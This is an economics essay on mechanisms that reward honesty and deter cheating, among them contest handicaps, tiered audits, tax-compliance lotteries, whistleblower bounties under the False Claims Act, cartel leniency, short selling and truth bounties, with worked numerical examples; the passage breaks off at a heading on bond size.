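An organiser can make it easier for honest contestants to win, instead of paying them. Golf, chess, go and polo all use handicaps to even the chances of unequal players. Mealem and Nitzan survey the theory of such rules in *Discrimination in Contests*. Economists mostly study them as ways of making people work harder. If one contestant values the prize twice as much as the other, that contestant works harder and is the favourite, but faces little pressure. Doubling the weight of the other's effort evens the contest and raises total effort by an eighth.

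The same weight can offset cheating if it goes to contestants whom a trusted body has certified as honest. Suppose their effort counts 1.5 times and a cheat's still counts twice. Two certified contestants share the prize equally and each net 0.25, as before. A cheat who faces one of them nets (2/3.5)² = 0.327, compared with 0.444 without the weight. Her gain from cheating falls from 0.194 to 0.077, and the fine needed at a one-in-four audit rate falls from 0.78 to 0.31 of the prize. Her honest rival nets 0.184 instead of 0.111, whereas a fine kept by the organiser would not compensate the rival. If everyone is honest, the weights cancel and the organiser pays only for certification.

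Some cheats will also get the certificate. Cheating doubles the value of their effort and the certificate multiplies it by 1.5, so their effort counts three times as much, and the weight no longer puts them at a disadvantage. The table assumes that contestants choose their efforts after learning who has a certificate.

| Weight on certified effort | Gain if no cheats are certified | Fine needed | Gain if half of cheats are certified | Fine needed |
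|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.78 | 0.194 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.077 | 0.31 | 0.136 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.097 | 0.39 |

A heavier weight can only partly make up for an unreliable certificate. If half of all cheats obtain the certificate, the weight has to be about 6.5 to make a fine unnecessary. If more than 56 per cent do, no weight is large enough, because a certified cheat nets 0.444 against a certified honest rival whatever the weight. Heavy weights also hurt honest people whom the certifier wrongly turns down or who can't afford to apply. At a weight of 2, an uncertified honest contestant nets 0.111 against a certified rival, the same as she would get against a cheat if there were no certificates. At a weight of 6.5, she nets 0.018.

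The organiser can't always choose the weight. A city that buys road repairs can write it into the scoring rules for bids. Mealem and Nitzan note that some auctions already subsidise bids from favoured firms, although for distributional reasons. The café owners can't set the weight themselves, because the value of a badge for verified reviews depends on what customers think of it.

A head start in the narrower sense adds a fixed amount to a contestant's effort instead of multiplying it. In a contest for shares, it works like a cash bonus. Mealem and Nitzan report a result by Franke and colleagues that contestants in such contests cut their own effort by exactly the amount of the head start. If certified contestants get a head start of 0.1, two of them competing each exert 0.15 instead of 0.25, still share the prize equally, and net 0.35. A contestant who cheats against one of them still takes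 two-thirds of the prize and nets 0.444. The gain from cheating therefore falls by 0.1, as it would with a bonus of 0.1, but an honest contestant who faces a cheat wins no more of the prize than before.

This head start reduces effort. That may be a serious loss in a sport or a research competition, but the public loses little if the effort was only advertising. Franke and colleagues found that fixed head starts raise total effort at least as much as weights do when the highest effort wins outright, whereas weights do at least as well in a contest for shares. They assumed that contestants value the prize differently and did not consider cheating.

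### Fewer inspections for a good record

An organiser can also reward honesty by checking honest people less often. Winston Harrington proposed a model of this kind in 1988 to explain a puzzle in US environmental regulation. As *Regulatory dealing* describes it, firms complied much of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying. In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves firms between them according to their records.

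Suppose a contest takes place every season, and one contestant always meets an honest rival, gains 0.194 by cheating, and cares as much about future seasons as about the present one. The organiser cannot fine her more than half of the prize. If the organiser audits everyone with probability 0.25, the expected fine is at most 0.125, which is less than she gains by cheating, so she cheats every season.

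Now the organiser keeps a trusted list and a watch list. She audits 20 per cent of contestants on the trusted list and moves those who cheated to the watch list without fining them. On the watch list she audits 30 per cent, fines cheats half of the prize, and returns contestants to the trusted list after a clean audit. The expected fine on the watch list is 0.15 of the prize, which is still less than the gain from cheating. But honesty is the better strategy there, because a contestant who cheats gives up her chance of returning to the trusted list, where she could cheat for several seasons without being fined. On average, a contestant cheats for five seasons and is then honest for about three before cheating again, so she cheats in 60 per cent of seasons instead of all of them. The average audit rate is 24 per cent, and she never pays a fine.

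The reward for good behaviour on the watch list is release, which gives a contestant an opportunity to cheat. The organiser can reduce cheating further by making the list harder to leave. If only one clean audit in three leads to release, a contestant stays on the list for an average of ten seasons and cheats in a third of all seasons. But once the average stay exceeds about 17 seasons, release is too distant to keep her honest, and she cheats on both lists.

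Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that a regulator can save inspections by moving firms into the strict group at random and releasing them only after a clean inspection. In the example, the organiser could stop auditing the trusted list and instead move a random fifth of its members to the watch list each season. The contestant would behave as before, and the average audit rate would fall from 24 to 12 per cent. But some people who never cheat would also end up on the watch list. Friesen also notes that the scheme that needs the fewest inspections is feasible only in a limited range of conditions.

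People may not calculate this carefully. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved laboratory participants between two such groups and found that compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts. A simple model in which people make imperfect decisions could explain the difference. *Regulatory dealing* suggests an alternative to Harrington's explanation of the original puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. If so, its leniency need not reflect anyone's record.

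A trusted list can reward people who never intend to cheat if audits are a nuisance to them. Suppose each audit costs an honest contestant 0.1 of the prize in time and disruption, and the organiser audits 20 per cent of the trusted list and 60 per cent of the watch list. A season on the watch list then costs her an extra 0.04, and an average stay of 12 seasons costs 0.48. Adding a fine of 0.5 brings the cost of being caught on the trusted list to 0.98. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected cost is 0.196, just enough to keep her honest there. Without the watch list, the fine would have to be 0.97.

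Customs authorities use this approach in trusted-trader schemes. Under the European Union's Authorised Economic Operator programme, for example, firms with good compliance records and adequate controls can get fewer checks and faster clearance. Faster clearance helps them compete with other importers, so the status works partly as a head start. It is hard to tell how much honesty such schemes produce, because firms that already follow the rules have the most reason to apply. Smugglers who gain the status also get lighter checks, so the authority has to keep auditing trusted firms often enough to find the smugglers among them.

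### Rewards for honest taxpayers

Taxpayers don't compete for a prize, but governments have offered them rewards on a scale that no laboratory can match. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) is about a local tax that a Protestant church district in Bavaria collects from its members. Members legally owe between €5 and €100 a year, depending on income. They work out the amount themselves, and the church had never used its right to check the payments against state tax records. The researchers made that comparison and found that about 79 per cent of members paid less than they owed, and most of these paid nothing. The other 21 per cent paid in full or gave extra, which the church encourages.

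In 2012, the church sent members randomly chosen versions of the tax letter. Some offered a chance to be thanked by name in local newspapers, some a chance to win €250 or €1,000, and some both. Compared with a simplified letter that offered no reward, these letters made people who had given extra the year before more likely to increase their payments, but made people who had underpaid less likely to. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary of a later version of the study, reports that underpayers were 16 per cent less likely to pay more. Letters that threatened an audit strongly increased underpayers' payments but had almost no effect on people who gave extra.

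The rewards did not meet the condition of separation, since anyone who paid at least €5 could win. A member who owed €100 could pay €5 and enter the draw on the same terms as someone who paid in full. Dwenger and colleagues chose this rule so that members would not infer anything about audits from the offer. The experiment therefore tested a reward for paying at least €5, and the reward's disappointing effect on underpayers is weaker evidence about a reward that only honest people can collect.

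The Argentine city of Santa Fe had an easier task, because it calculates each owner's property tax itself and knows who has paid. On 16 December 2008 it announced a lottery for owners who paid their 2008 bills before 12 January 2009, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Evidence from the Randomization of Public Works*. The city drew 400 winners from 72,742 properties, recognised them publicly, and promised each a new pavement in front of the property, which owners there must normally provide themselves. The bank estimated that the average pavement was worth about ten years of tax.

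*Public good provision and property tax compliance* (Carrillo, Castro and Scartascini, 2021) found that the offer led few owners to settle old debts in order to enter. This is not surprising, because the chance of winning was about 1 in 180, which made the prize worth around 20 days' tax on average, and owners had less than four weeks to respond.

*Do Rewards Work?* (Carrillo, Castro and Scartascini, 2017), an earlier version of the study, estimated that winning did make taxpayers 3 percentage points more likely than other entrants to pay on time over the next few years. Public recognition alone raised on-time payment by about 5 points for a short time, while receiving the pavement raised it by about 7 points, and that effect lasted longer. About 86 per cent of taxpayers who paid at all already did so on time, so 7 points was half of the possible improvement. In areas with poor public services,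 neighbours who had not entered the lottery also became about 15 points more likely to pay at all. Carrillo and colleagues think that the pavements showed people that the city was using their money well and that others nearby were paying. If so, the benefit came more from trust in the city than from the reward for honesty, and a contest organiser could not count on the same effect from a cash bonus.

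A prize can even damage the behaviour it rewards. Since 2004, Montevideo has held draws in which taxpayers with good records can win a year free of tax. Dunning, Monestier and colleagues (2015), in *Is paying taxes habit-forming?*, found that winners were 3 percentage points less likely to pay afterwards, for up to three years. The year off probably broke their habit of paying, since winning had no such effect for types of tax where it did not usually interrupt payments. Flyers the researchers sent about the lottery raised payment no more than a plain reminder that the tax was due. Flyers about punishments did no better than the reminder, although taxpayers with bad records who received them were about 4 percentage points more likely to pay than those who received nothing.

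### Whether payment weakens the motive to be honest

All of these schemes add a reward to whatever already makes people honest. Critics object that the reward may replace some of that motivation, which economists call crowding out. In experiments that Gneezy and Rustichini published in 2000, people paid a small amount for a task did worse than people paid nothing, while larger payments improved results.

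The contest model can show why the size of a reward might matter. Suppose cheating gains a contestant 0.194 of the prize, but her conscience makes it cost her 0.15. An average reward of 0.05 for honesty raises the total cost of cheating to 0.20, enough to offset the gain. But if the payment makes honesty feel like a job and her cost of conscience drops to 0.08, the total is 0.13, and she cheats. The organiser would then have to offer at least 0.114 to keep her honest. An expected fine of 0.05 would have worked better, as long as fines don't weaken the conscience in the same way.

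Bénabou and Tirole proposed a somewhat different mechanism in 2006, in which people act well partly to show others, and themselves, what sort of person they are. If an organiser pays for honesty, onlookers can't tell whether someone is honest by character or for the money, so honesty earns less credit. Abeler and colleagues found that people care about being seen as honest, which gives this argument some support.

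The Bavarian experiment directly tested whether money spoils the signal, by offering public thanks in one letter and the same thanks plus a chance of €1,000 in another. If it does, people who gave extra should have responded less to the second letter, but they responded about equally to both. Threats of an audit did not make them give less either, and Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) conclude in the published version of the study that there was no crowding out. However, this evidence comes from people who volunteered more than they owed, and they may have firmer motives than an ordinary honest contestant.

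Underpayers responded badly to rewards, but conscience was not what had made most of them pay. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that the offer made a compulsory tax look voluntary. A bonus for clean athletes might similarly make doping look normal, which would be a reason to keep the penalty as well as paying the bonus.

People with a weak motive to be honest may be the most likely to lose it. Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016) found that telling people about a legal norm weakened this group's motivation but didn't affect strongly motivated people. That message involved no money, so crowding out, where it occurs, isn't only a problem with rewards. Cash may still be a poor choice of reward. Carrillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Koessler and others in which taxpayers could earn a reward by keeping a promise to pay on time, and only a non-financial reward increased payment.

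Henderson's results partly fit the objection. The $1 reward may have increased cheating and the $10 reward may have reduced it, which would make sense if only large payments outweigh the loss of motive. But a 10 per cent chance of $1 is worth the same on average as a 1 per cent chance of $10, so people would have to be reacting to the size of the reward and largely ignoring the odds.

How much a spoiled signal matters in a contest depends on what the audience wants to know. The cafés' customers want reviews they can trust, whether an owner keeps hers genuine out of principle or for a bonus. Her motive matters, though, if they also take her reviews as a sign of how clean her kitchen is, because nobody pays her to be honest about that.

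## Bounties for exposing dishonesty

A bounty is money paid to whoever exposes someone else's dishonesty. It gives a reason to speak to employees, suppliers, teammates and rivals, who often know about cheating that an audit would probably miss. For example, the person who writes fake reviews for the café knows which ones are fake, even though customers can't tell.

Exposing a cheat sometimes benefits an honest contestant even without a bounty. In the café contest, an honest owner's payoff rises from 0.111 to 0.250 of the prize if exposing her rival's fake reviews makes the rival give them up. But in a crowded contest, all the honest contestants share the benefit of exposing one cheat, so each has little reason to bear the burden alone. An employee who sees the cheating from inside may gain nothing by exposing it and lose her job.

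### What a witness gains and loses

Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, wrote the witness's decision as a simple condition for someone who can sue a fraudster and keep part of the money recovered. She sues if

πsR > C

where π is the probability that the suit succeeds, R is the amount recovered, s is her share of it, and C is what reporting costs her, including retaliation and a damaged career as well as legal expenses.

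Suppose a clinic has billed the government $1 million for treatments it never gave, and a clerk has the records. If she sues and wins, the clinic must pay three times the false bills, or $3 million, and she gets 20 per cent of that, or $600,000. She thinks she has a 35 per cent chance of winning, so her expected award is $210,000. If she expects suing to cost her $150,000 in lost earnings and expenses, she is better off suing. If the clinic had overbilled by only half as much, her expected award would be $105,000 and she would be better off keeping quiet. She breaks even when the fraud is about $714,000.

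The clinic's owner can make the same calculation before he cheats. If he is sure that the clerk will report a $1 million fraud, he expects to pay 0.35 × $3 million = $1.05 million, slightly more than he gains. But if there is a one-in-five chance that nobody reports it, his expected payment falls to $840,000 and the fraud is profitable. With triple damages, the chance of a report multiplied by the chance that it succeeds must be at least one in three to deter him.

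He may also respond by cheating less. A $700,000 fraud is too small to be worth reporting for the clerk, so he can keep all of it. Or he can pay her to stay silent. Reporting the $1 million fraud is worth only $60,000 to her after her costs, while her silence saves him $1.05 million on average. Bribery is risky because it gives her more evidence against him, and it gets expensive if several people have the records. A bounty therefore works better against a fraud that needs many people.

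### Why some lies survive

Unlike the clerk, who found the evidence in the course of her work, an outsider has to search for it and may find that most of the claims she checks are true. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other whether to check.

Suppose that checking a claim costs c, and exposing a false one pays a bounty B. If a share x of claims is false, and the checker can't tell in advance which ones, each check brings in xB on average. She therefore checks only if

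xB ≥ c, or x ≥ c/B.

If checking a claim costs c = 10 and the bounty is B = 500, checking pays only if at least 2 per cent of claims are false. If fewer are false, outsiders stop checking, lying becomes safe, and the share of false claims rises. If more are false, more outsiders check, and the share falls because lying becomes too risky. In equilibrium about 2 per cent of claims are false, provided that at least 2 per cent of speakers are willing to lie.

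How much outsiders check depends on what speakers gain or lose by lying. Suppose a liar gains 100 if nobody checks, and gains nothing and pays a fine of 400 if somebody does. He is indifferent between lying and honesty when outsiders check one claim in five, because his expected gain (0.8 × 100) then equals his expected fine (0.2 × 400). So out of 1,000 claims, 20 are false and outsiders check 200. They find four of the false claims and miss the other 16, spending 2,000 on checks and collecting 2,000 in bounties.

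Raising the fine to 900 would leave the share of false claims at 2 per cent, although outsiders would need to check only one claim in ten to keep speakers indifferent. A larger bounty does reduce the share, to 0.2 per cent if B is 5,000, but no finite bounty reduces it to zero if checking costs anything. If the bounty is a percentage of the fine, raising the fine helps because it raises the bounty too. Competition between checkers increases the share of false claims. If two people check the same claim and only the first to expose it gets the bounty, each can expect half of it, so checking doesn't pay until 4 per cent of claims are false.

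An organiser who wants fewer lies than this has to pay for audits that lose money. She can also try to reach insiders like the clerk, who can find lies with almost no effort but may face retaliation for reporting them.

### The False Claims Act

The largest test of this idea is the False Claims Act, which the US Congress passed in 1863 because suppliers were defrauding the Union Army. It lets a private person sue anyone who has cheated the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit. Congress strengthened the Act in 1986 by raising damages from double to triple the government's loss and giving whistleblowers a larger role.

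A whistleblower files her suit under seal, so only the government learns of it. The Justice Department then investigates, typically for about two years, and decides whether to take over the case. According to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025), a successful whistleblower gets 15 to 25 per cent of the proceeds if the government joins and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't.

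Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments under the Act also reached a record of more than $6.8 billion, with over $5.3 billion of that from private suits. The total includes large judgments under appeal, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen Pharmaceuticals, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, so some of this money may never be paid.

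Whistleblowers received only $330 million that year, or about 6 per cent of the recoveries in their suits, according to National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026). Leaving out the Janssen verdict raises the figure only to about 9 per cent, still well below the legal minimum of 15. Some awards may not have been final, or some of the money may have come from claims the whistleblowers didn't originally make. If low payments persist, future witnesses may expect a smaller s than the law seems to promise.

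#### What happens to whistleblowers

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used more than 5,000 suits filed between 1994 and 2012 to estimate what whistleblowers gain and lose by reporting. About 18.5 per cent of the suits settled, for an average of $3.8 million, and whistleblowers got about 20 per cent of the settlement. Multiplying these figures gives an expected award of about $140,000 per suit, which arrives an average of four years after filing.

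Among employees who had first reported the problem internally, 37 per cent said their employer fired them, 16 per cent reported harassment and 10 per cent reported threats. About a fifth said their employer did not retaliate. The 89 whistleblowers with career profiles on a networking site had an average gap of 1.1 years before their next job. Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same firms and found that the whistleblowers earned up to $6,500 a year less, even ten years later. At that rate, the expected award covers more than 20 years of lost income, or about 13 if the whistleblower also goes 1.1 years without a typical salary of $50,600.

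This comparison probably makes whistleblowing look safer than it is. It uses the median income in each person's neighbourhood because the researchers couldn't see actual incomes, so someone who takes a large pay cut but stays in the same house would show no loss. The average award is also a poor guide, because a few huge cases dominate it. Leder-Luis found that health care suits settled for $22.7 million on average, but the median settlement was $1.5 million and the median award was $250,000. Only 35.7 per cent of these suits recovered anything. Multiplying that rate by the median award gives about $89,000, from which a lawyer may take a share.

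Larger awards seem to bring out more witnesses. Three appeals court decisions, issued at different times, made suits more lucrative in some parts of the country but not in others. Dey and colleagues found that the courts in those areas received 6.9 per cent more suits afterwards. The government spent about 36 per cent longer investigating the average suit and joined slightly more suits, and a slightly larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra money had attracted mainly hopeless cases, the government would probably have dismissed more suits quickly and joined fewer.

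#### Whether the suits deter fraud

A bounty is meant mainly to prevent fraud, while recoveries show only that suits catch it. Leder-Luis studied prevention in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65 and the disabled. He grouped suits about similar conduct and took the four largest groups for which he had data. He then compared spending on the suspect treatments with spending on other treatments, where it had grown in a similar way. Over the five years after the first suit in each group, Medicare spent about $18.9 billion less than he estimated it would have without the suits. The settlements in these cases came to $1.9 billion.

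In one of the four groups, hospitals manipulated their cost figures to collect extra payments that Medicare reserves for unusually expensive patients. One hospital company settled for $788 million. Medicare's extra payments were around $500 million a month when the whistleblower sued and then fell by more than half, which suggests that many hospitals not named in the suit also changed their billing. But Medicare changed its formula for these payments around 2004, which may explain some of the fall.

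The savings are large compared with what the government spends on such cases, which Leder-Luis put at less than $108.5 million in 2018. But he chose cases with settlements of more than $100 million, which together represent only about 7 per cent of what health care whistleblowers have recovered. A typical suit probably deters much less. One group of cases concerned the promotion of Botox for unapproved uses such as headaches. Regulators later approved it for migraines, so not all of the spending the suits prevented was waste. On the other hand, the estimate excludes frauds that people never attempted because they feared a whistleblower.

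#### The constitutional challenge

Defendants have argued that the False Claims Act gives private people powers that belong to the President. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer of inflating Medicare bills. The judge held that a whistleblower who sues for the government is a federal officer, and that nobody had appointed Zafirov as one.

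The Eleventh Circuit, an appeals court, reversed this decision on 1 September 2026. The court reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas a whistleblower's role ends with her case and pays at most a single award (LAW.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, 2026). According to Chenery's *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (2026), every other appeals court that has considered this question has reached the same result. The Eleventh Circuit sent two other arguments back to the Florida court without deciding them. They concern the President's executive power and his duty to see that the laws are carried out.

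The Supreme Court may settle the matter. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* explains that at least three justices have expressed concern about private suits, and four must agree to accept a case. The appeal over the Janssen verdict raises the same issue, but the court hearing it has referred the parties to mediation. Judge Don Willett of the Fifth Circuit also wrote about his doubts about the Act in November 2026, according to the blog post *Suing the Government in the Government’s Name* (2026).

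If private suits were no longer allowed, the government could still pay for tips and bring the cases itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, already does this. In the first ten years of its programme, it received more than 52,000 tips and paid $1.1 billion to 214 people, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. Few tips led to an award, and these counts don't measure how much fraud the programme deterred. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can continue alone if the government declines to join the suit. In 2025, health care suits that the government declined accounted for $2.27 billion, slightly more than the suits it joined, although the Janssen verdict probably makes up most of that.

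### Rewards for informers in a cartel

The people who know most about a conspiracy are usually part of it. In a cartel, for example, firms secretly agree to keep prices high, and any of them could prove it. A firm that confesses would normally be fined, so competition authorities offer leniency, which spares the first firm to report from the fine.

Suppose two firms each make 20 from a cartel. The authority has a one-in-ten chance of discovering it on its own, and the fine is 100. If both firms report, each has an even chance of being first, and the second pays the full fine. The table gives a firm's expected payoff.

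| | Other firm stays silent | Other firm reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 10 | −100 |
| Report, no leniency | −100 | −100 |
| Report, leniency for the first | 0 | −50 |
| Report, leniency and a reward of 30 for the first | 30 | −35 |

Without leniency, neither firm gains by reporting. With leniency, a firm does better to report if it thinks the chance that the other will report is more than one in six. But two firms that trust each other can still stay silent and make 10 each. A reward of more than 10 breaks even this cartel, because each firm then does better to report whatever the other does. The firms can't make money by forming a cartel just to expose it, since one would collect 30 and the other would pay 100.

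Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on rewards for informers. In *Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2007), groups of three participants played firms that could agree on a price once and then report the agreement. Leniency led to lower prices than a rule that fined informers in full, but offering informers a share of the other firms' fines did not lower prices further.

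In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) had pairs of participants set prices repeatedly. Fines without leniency for informers reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because participants would report a partner who undercut them even though they were fined too. Leniency deterred more cartels, but the surviving ones became more stable. When informers could earn a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

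Repetition may explain the difference. Firms that meet only once already have a strong reason to undercut each other, so a reward adds little. In a lasting cartel, a reward offers a way to profit from breaking an agreement that would otherwise hold. But the experiments also differ in other ways, and laboratory participants don't risk their careers or prison.

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division has relied mainly on leniency for companies since the 1990s, but in July 2025 it began to reward individual informers. An informer can get 15 to 30 per cent of a criminal fine of at least $1 million. Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Division Offers New Incentives For Reporting Antitrust Violations* lists people who can't claim a reward, including those who started or led the scheme or forced others to join. This stops ringleaders from profiting from a crime they organised, but it also excludes people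 who may have the best evidence.

The division made its first award on 29 January 2026, paying $1 million to an anonymous informer whose reports led to charges against EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used cars (National Law Review, *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award*, 2026). EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine over a scheme in which bidders colluded and placed fake bids. This appears to be the only award so far. Mondaq's *DOJ's First Antitrust Whistleblower Payout Signals A New Enforcement Playbook* quotes an official who described "a frenzy of people coming forward", and argues that companies now have to reach the authorities before their own employees do, as well as before their rivals. One award and an official's impression can't show whether there are fewer cartels.

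Sport also offers leniency. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, a doped athlete who gives substantial help in catching others can have most of a ban suspended. A clean rival may have a stronger incentive if forfeited prizes go to the runner-up, because her bounty is then the whole prize. If she can demand a test of the winner for a fee of 5 per cent of the prize, she does so whenever she thinks there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the winner cheated. But a runner-up who has doped would fail her own test and receive nothing, so everyone has a reason to keep quiet where doping is common.

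Floyd Landis, the best-known informer in cycling, was paid under the False Claims Act. The US Postal Service had sponsored the team he and Lance Armstrong rode for, so Landis could argue that Armstrong's doping had defrauded the government. He sued in 2010, after losing his own Tour de France title for doping. Armstrong, who had long since retired, settled for $5 million in 2018, and Landis received $1.1 million.

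### Short-selling

Investors can collect a bounty for exposing a dishonest company without help from any authority. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. If the price falls, she keeps the difference. After selling the borrowed shares, an activist short seller publishes evidence that something is wrong with the company.

Suppose a short seller borrows a million shares and sells them at $50. Her report convinces other investors that the company invented its sales, the price drops to $30, and she makes $20 million. If each investigation costs $400,000 and she can't tell beforehand which companies are lying, investigating pays when at least one company in 50 turns out to be fraudulent. This threshold is the inspection-game limit again, and it is higher in practice because she pays to borrow the shares and may lose money if the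 price rises before others believe her.

A short seller's bounty is largest for big companies with many investors, and it can arrive within days, while a whistleblower waits years. But it depends on what the market believes, and the company may have powerful defenders. When short sellers and journalists questioned the accounting of the German payments company Wirecard, the country's financial regulator banned new short positions in its shares for two months in 2019. Wirecard collapsed the next year after admitting that €1.9 billion in its bank accounts probably didn't exist.

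A short seller can profit as much from a false report as from a true one if the share price stays down long enough to buy the shares back. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts found that share prices tended to drop after pseudonymous attacks on companies and then recover sharply, as one would expect if some of the attacks were misleading. One safeguard would be to make short sellers keep their positions for a fixed time after publishing, so that others could check their claims before the sellers could take their profits. But honest short sellers would also bear more risk, and some would stop investigating.

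### False accusations, delay and lost trust

#### False accusations

A false accuser, like a real witness, weighs the expected award against the cost of reporting. Suppose a witness with good evidence has a 40 per cent chance of success and expects reporting to cost her $100,000. She needs an award of more than $250,000. A false accuser has only a 5 per cent chance of success, perhaps through a settlement if the accused wants to avoid a trial, but he has already left the firm and risks only $5,000. He needs an award of more than $100,000, so any award large enough to attract the witness also attracts him.

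A penalty for failed accusations can deter the bluffer but not the witness. With an award of $300,000 and a penalty of $20,000, the witness expects to gain $8,000 and the bluffer to lose $9,000. But the penalty also falls on honest people whose evidence proves too weak. If the witness's chance of success were 35 per cent instead of 40, she would report only if there were no penalty.

The False Claims Act relies more on screening. It bars suits that copy an earlier one or repeat what is already public, which stops people from claiming awards for information the government already has. The seal protects the accused from publicity during the first investigation. The government can also have a suit dismissed over the whistleblower's objection, even after declining to join it. The Fifth Circuit upheld such a dismissal in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*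 (Willett, 2026). Brook Jackson had challenged the scientific integrity of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trials, and the government argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be expensive to litigate. The power to dismiss saves money on weak suits, but a government could also use it to end a good suit that embarrasses it.

It's hard to say how many suits are false. Most recover nothing, but Leder-Luis notes that some sound cases fail because they cost too much to pursue, while some frivolous ones settle because the defendant doesn't want to risk a trial.

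#### Waiting for a larger award

An award based on past losses grows for as long as the fraud continues, so a witness may gain by waiting. If the clinic steals $1 million a year and the clerk gets 20 per cent of triple damages, each year adds $600,000 to her possible award. Her main risk is that somebody else files first. If that happens at a constant rate h a year, her expected award after t years is proportional to

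t × e^(−ht)

which is largest when t = 1/h. If the rate is 0.25, she does best to wait four years, and if it is 0.5, two years. A rule that only the first to file gets paid therefore shortens the delay when several people know about the fraud, but does little when there is just one witness. It also gives a second witness less reason to come forward, even if her evidence is better.

Paying earlier may help. The Justice Department (2026) announced a programme in October that pays $10,000 to $30,000 when a tip leads to criminal charges for certain kinds of fraud, rather than at the end of the case. One drawback is that it pays for some tips before a court has tested them. The payment is also much smaller than the clerk's losses, and she still has a reason to wait because she remains eligible for a larger reward later.

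Leder-Luis suggests paying whistleblowers partly for the fraud their suits prevent. This would reward a witness who reports a fraud in its first month, when there is almost nothing to recover. But nobody can observe how much the fraudster would have stolen, so the payment would depend on a disputed estimate.

#### Trust between colleagues

Bounties work against cartels by making members distrust each other, but the same distrust does harm in an honest workplace. People may stop discussing mistakes if a colleague could profit from reporting them, and an employee who hopes for an award may go straight to the authorities instead of telling a manager who could fix the problem.

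Dey and colleagues looked for the second effect and didn't find it. When appeals courts made awards more generous, the share of employee whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall. But the data include only people who eventually sued, so they can't show whether other employees became less open with each other.

The usual safeguard is to encourage people to report to their employer first, as a 2019 European Union directive does. This lets an honest firm correct a mistake, but it also warns a dishonest firm that someone has witnessed its misconduct. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues read, employees who had reported internally said that the firm ignored 60 per cent of the allegations, tried to cover up 10 per cent and investigated 6 per cent. Firms that dealt with the problem properly would rarely appear in these figures, because their employees had no reason to sue.

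## Bonds staked on the truth of a claim

Governments and markets pay most of the bounties for exposing lies, but a speaker can also offer one to anyone who proves her own claim false. In the nineteenth century the makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball, a supposed flu remedy, promised £100 to anyone who used it and still caught flu, and deposited £1,000 at a bank to show they could pay. The law professor Yonathan Arbel called this the first truth bounty, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. One customer who caught flu had to sue to get her money. Modern proposals avoid this problem by having a third party hold the stake.

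The speaker hands over her bond, and the claim is labeled so that the audience knows about the bond. For a fixed period, anyone may challenge the claim by paying a fee and presenting evidence, and an arbiter then decides whether the claim is false. If the arbiter rules it false, the challenger gets the bond. Otherwise, the speaker gets the bond back and the challenger loses the fee. If nobody challenges the claim, the speaker gets her bond back at the end of the period and nobody has to pay for a ruling.

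In *Truth Bounties*, Arbel and Gilbert (2024) proposed contracts of this kind for news outlets, politicians and private individuals. Readers would see at once whether a claim carried a bounty, whether anyone had challenged it, and who had won. In *Proposal*, Van Alstyne (2020) designed a similar pledge for political advertisements on social media, which later work calls a truth warrant. The economist Robin Hanson suggested bonds for news articles in *News Accuracy Bonds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

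| | Truth bounties (Arbel and Gilbert) | Honest-ad pledges (Van Alstyne) | News accuracy bonds (Hanson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the sum | The speaker | The platform sets a minimum, and advertisers may stake more | The publisher |
| Who judges | Private arbitrators | Independent fact-checkers or a jury | Certified judging organisations |
| Who gets a forfeited bond | Anyone who proves the claim false | The injured party | Anyone who proves the article wrong |
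| What a challenger pays | A small percentage of the bounty, with a minimum | A non-refundable fee that covers the fact check | The cost of judging, refunded double if the challenge succeeds |

It matters who gets the bond because a liar may have an accomplice. If anyone can collect it, the liar can ask a friend to challenge him once he has gained from the lie, and together they lose only the fee. Paying only the injured party makes this harder, but gives fewer people a reason to check the claim. Another remedy is to give half of the bond to the challenger and the rest to a charity. A liar with an accomplice then loses at least half of the bond, so it has to be about twice as large to deter him.

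### How large the bond must be

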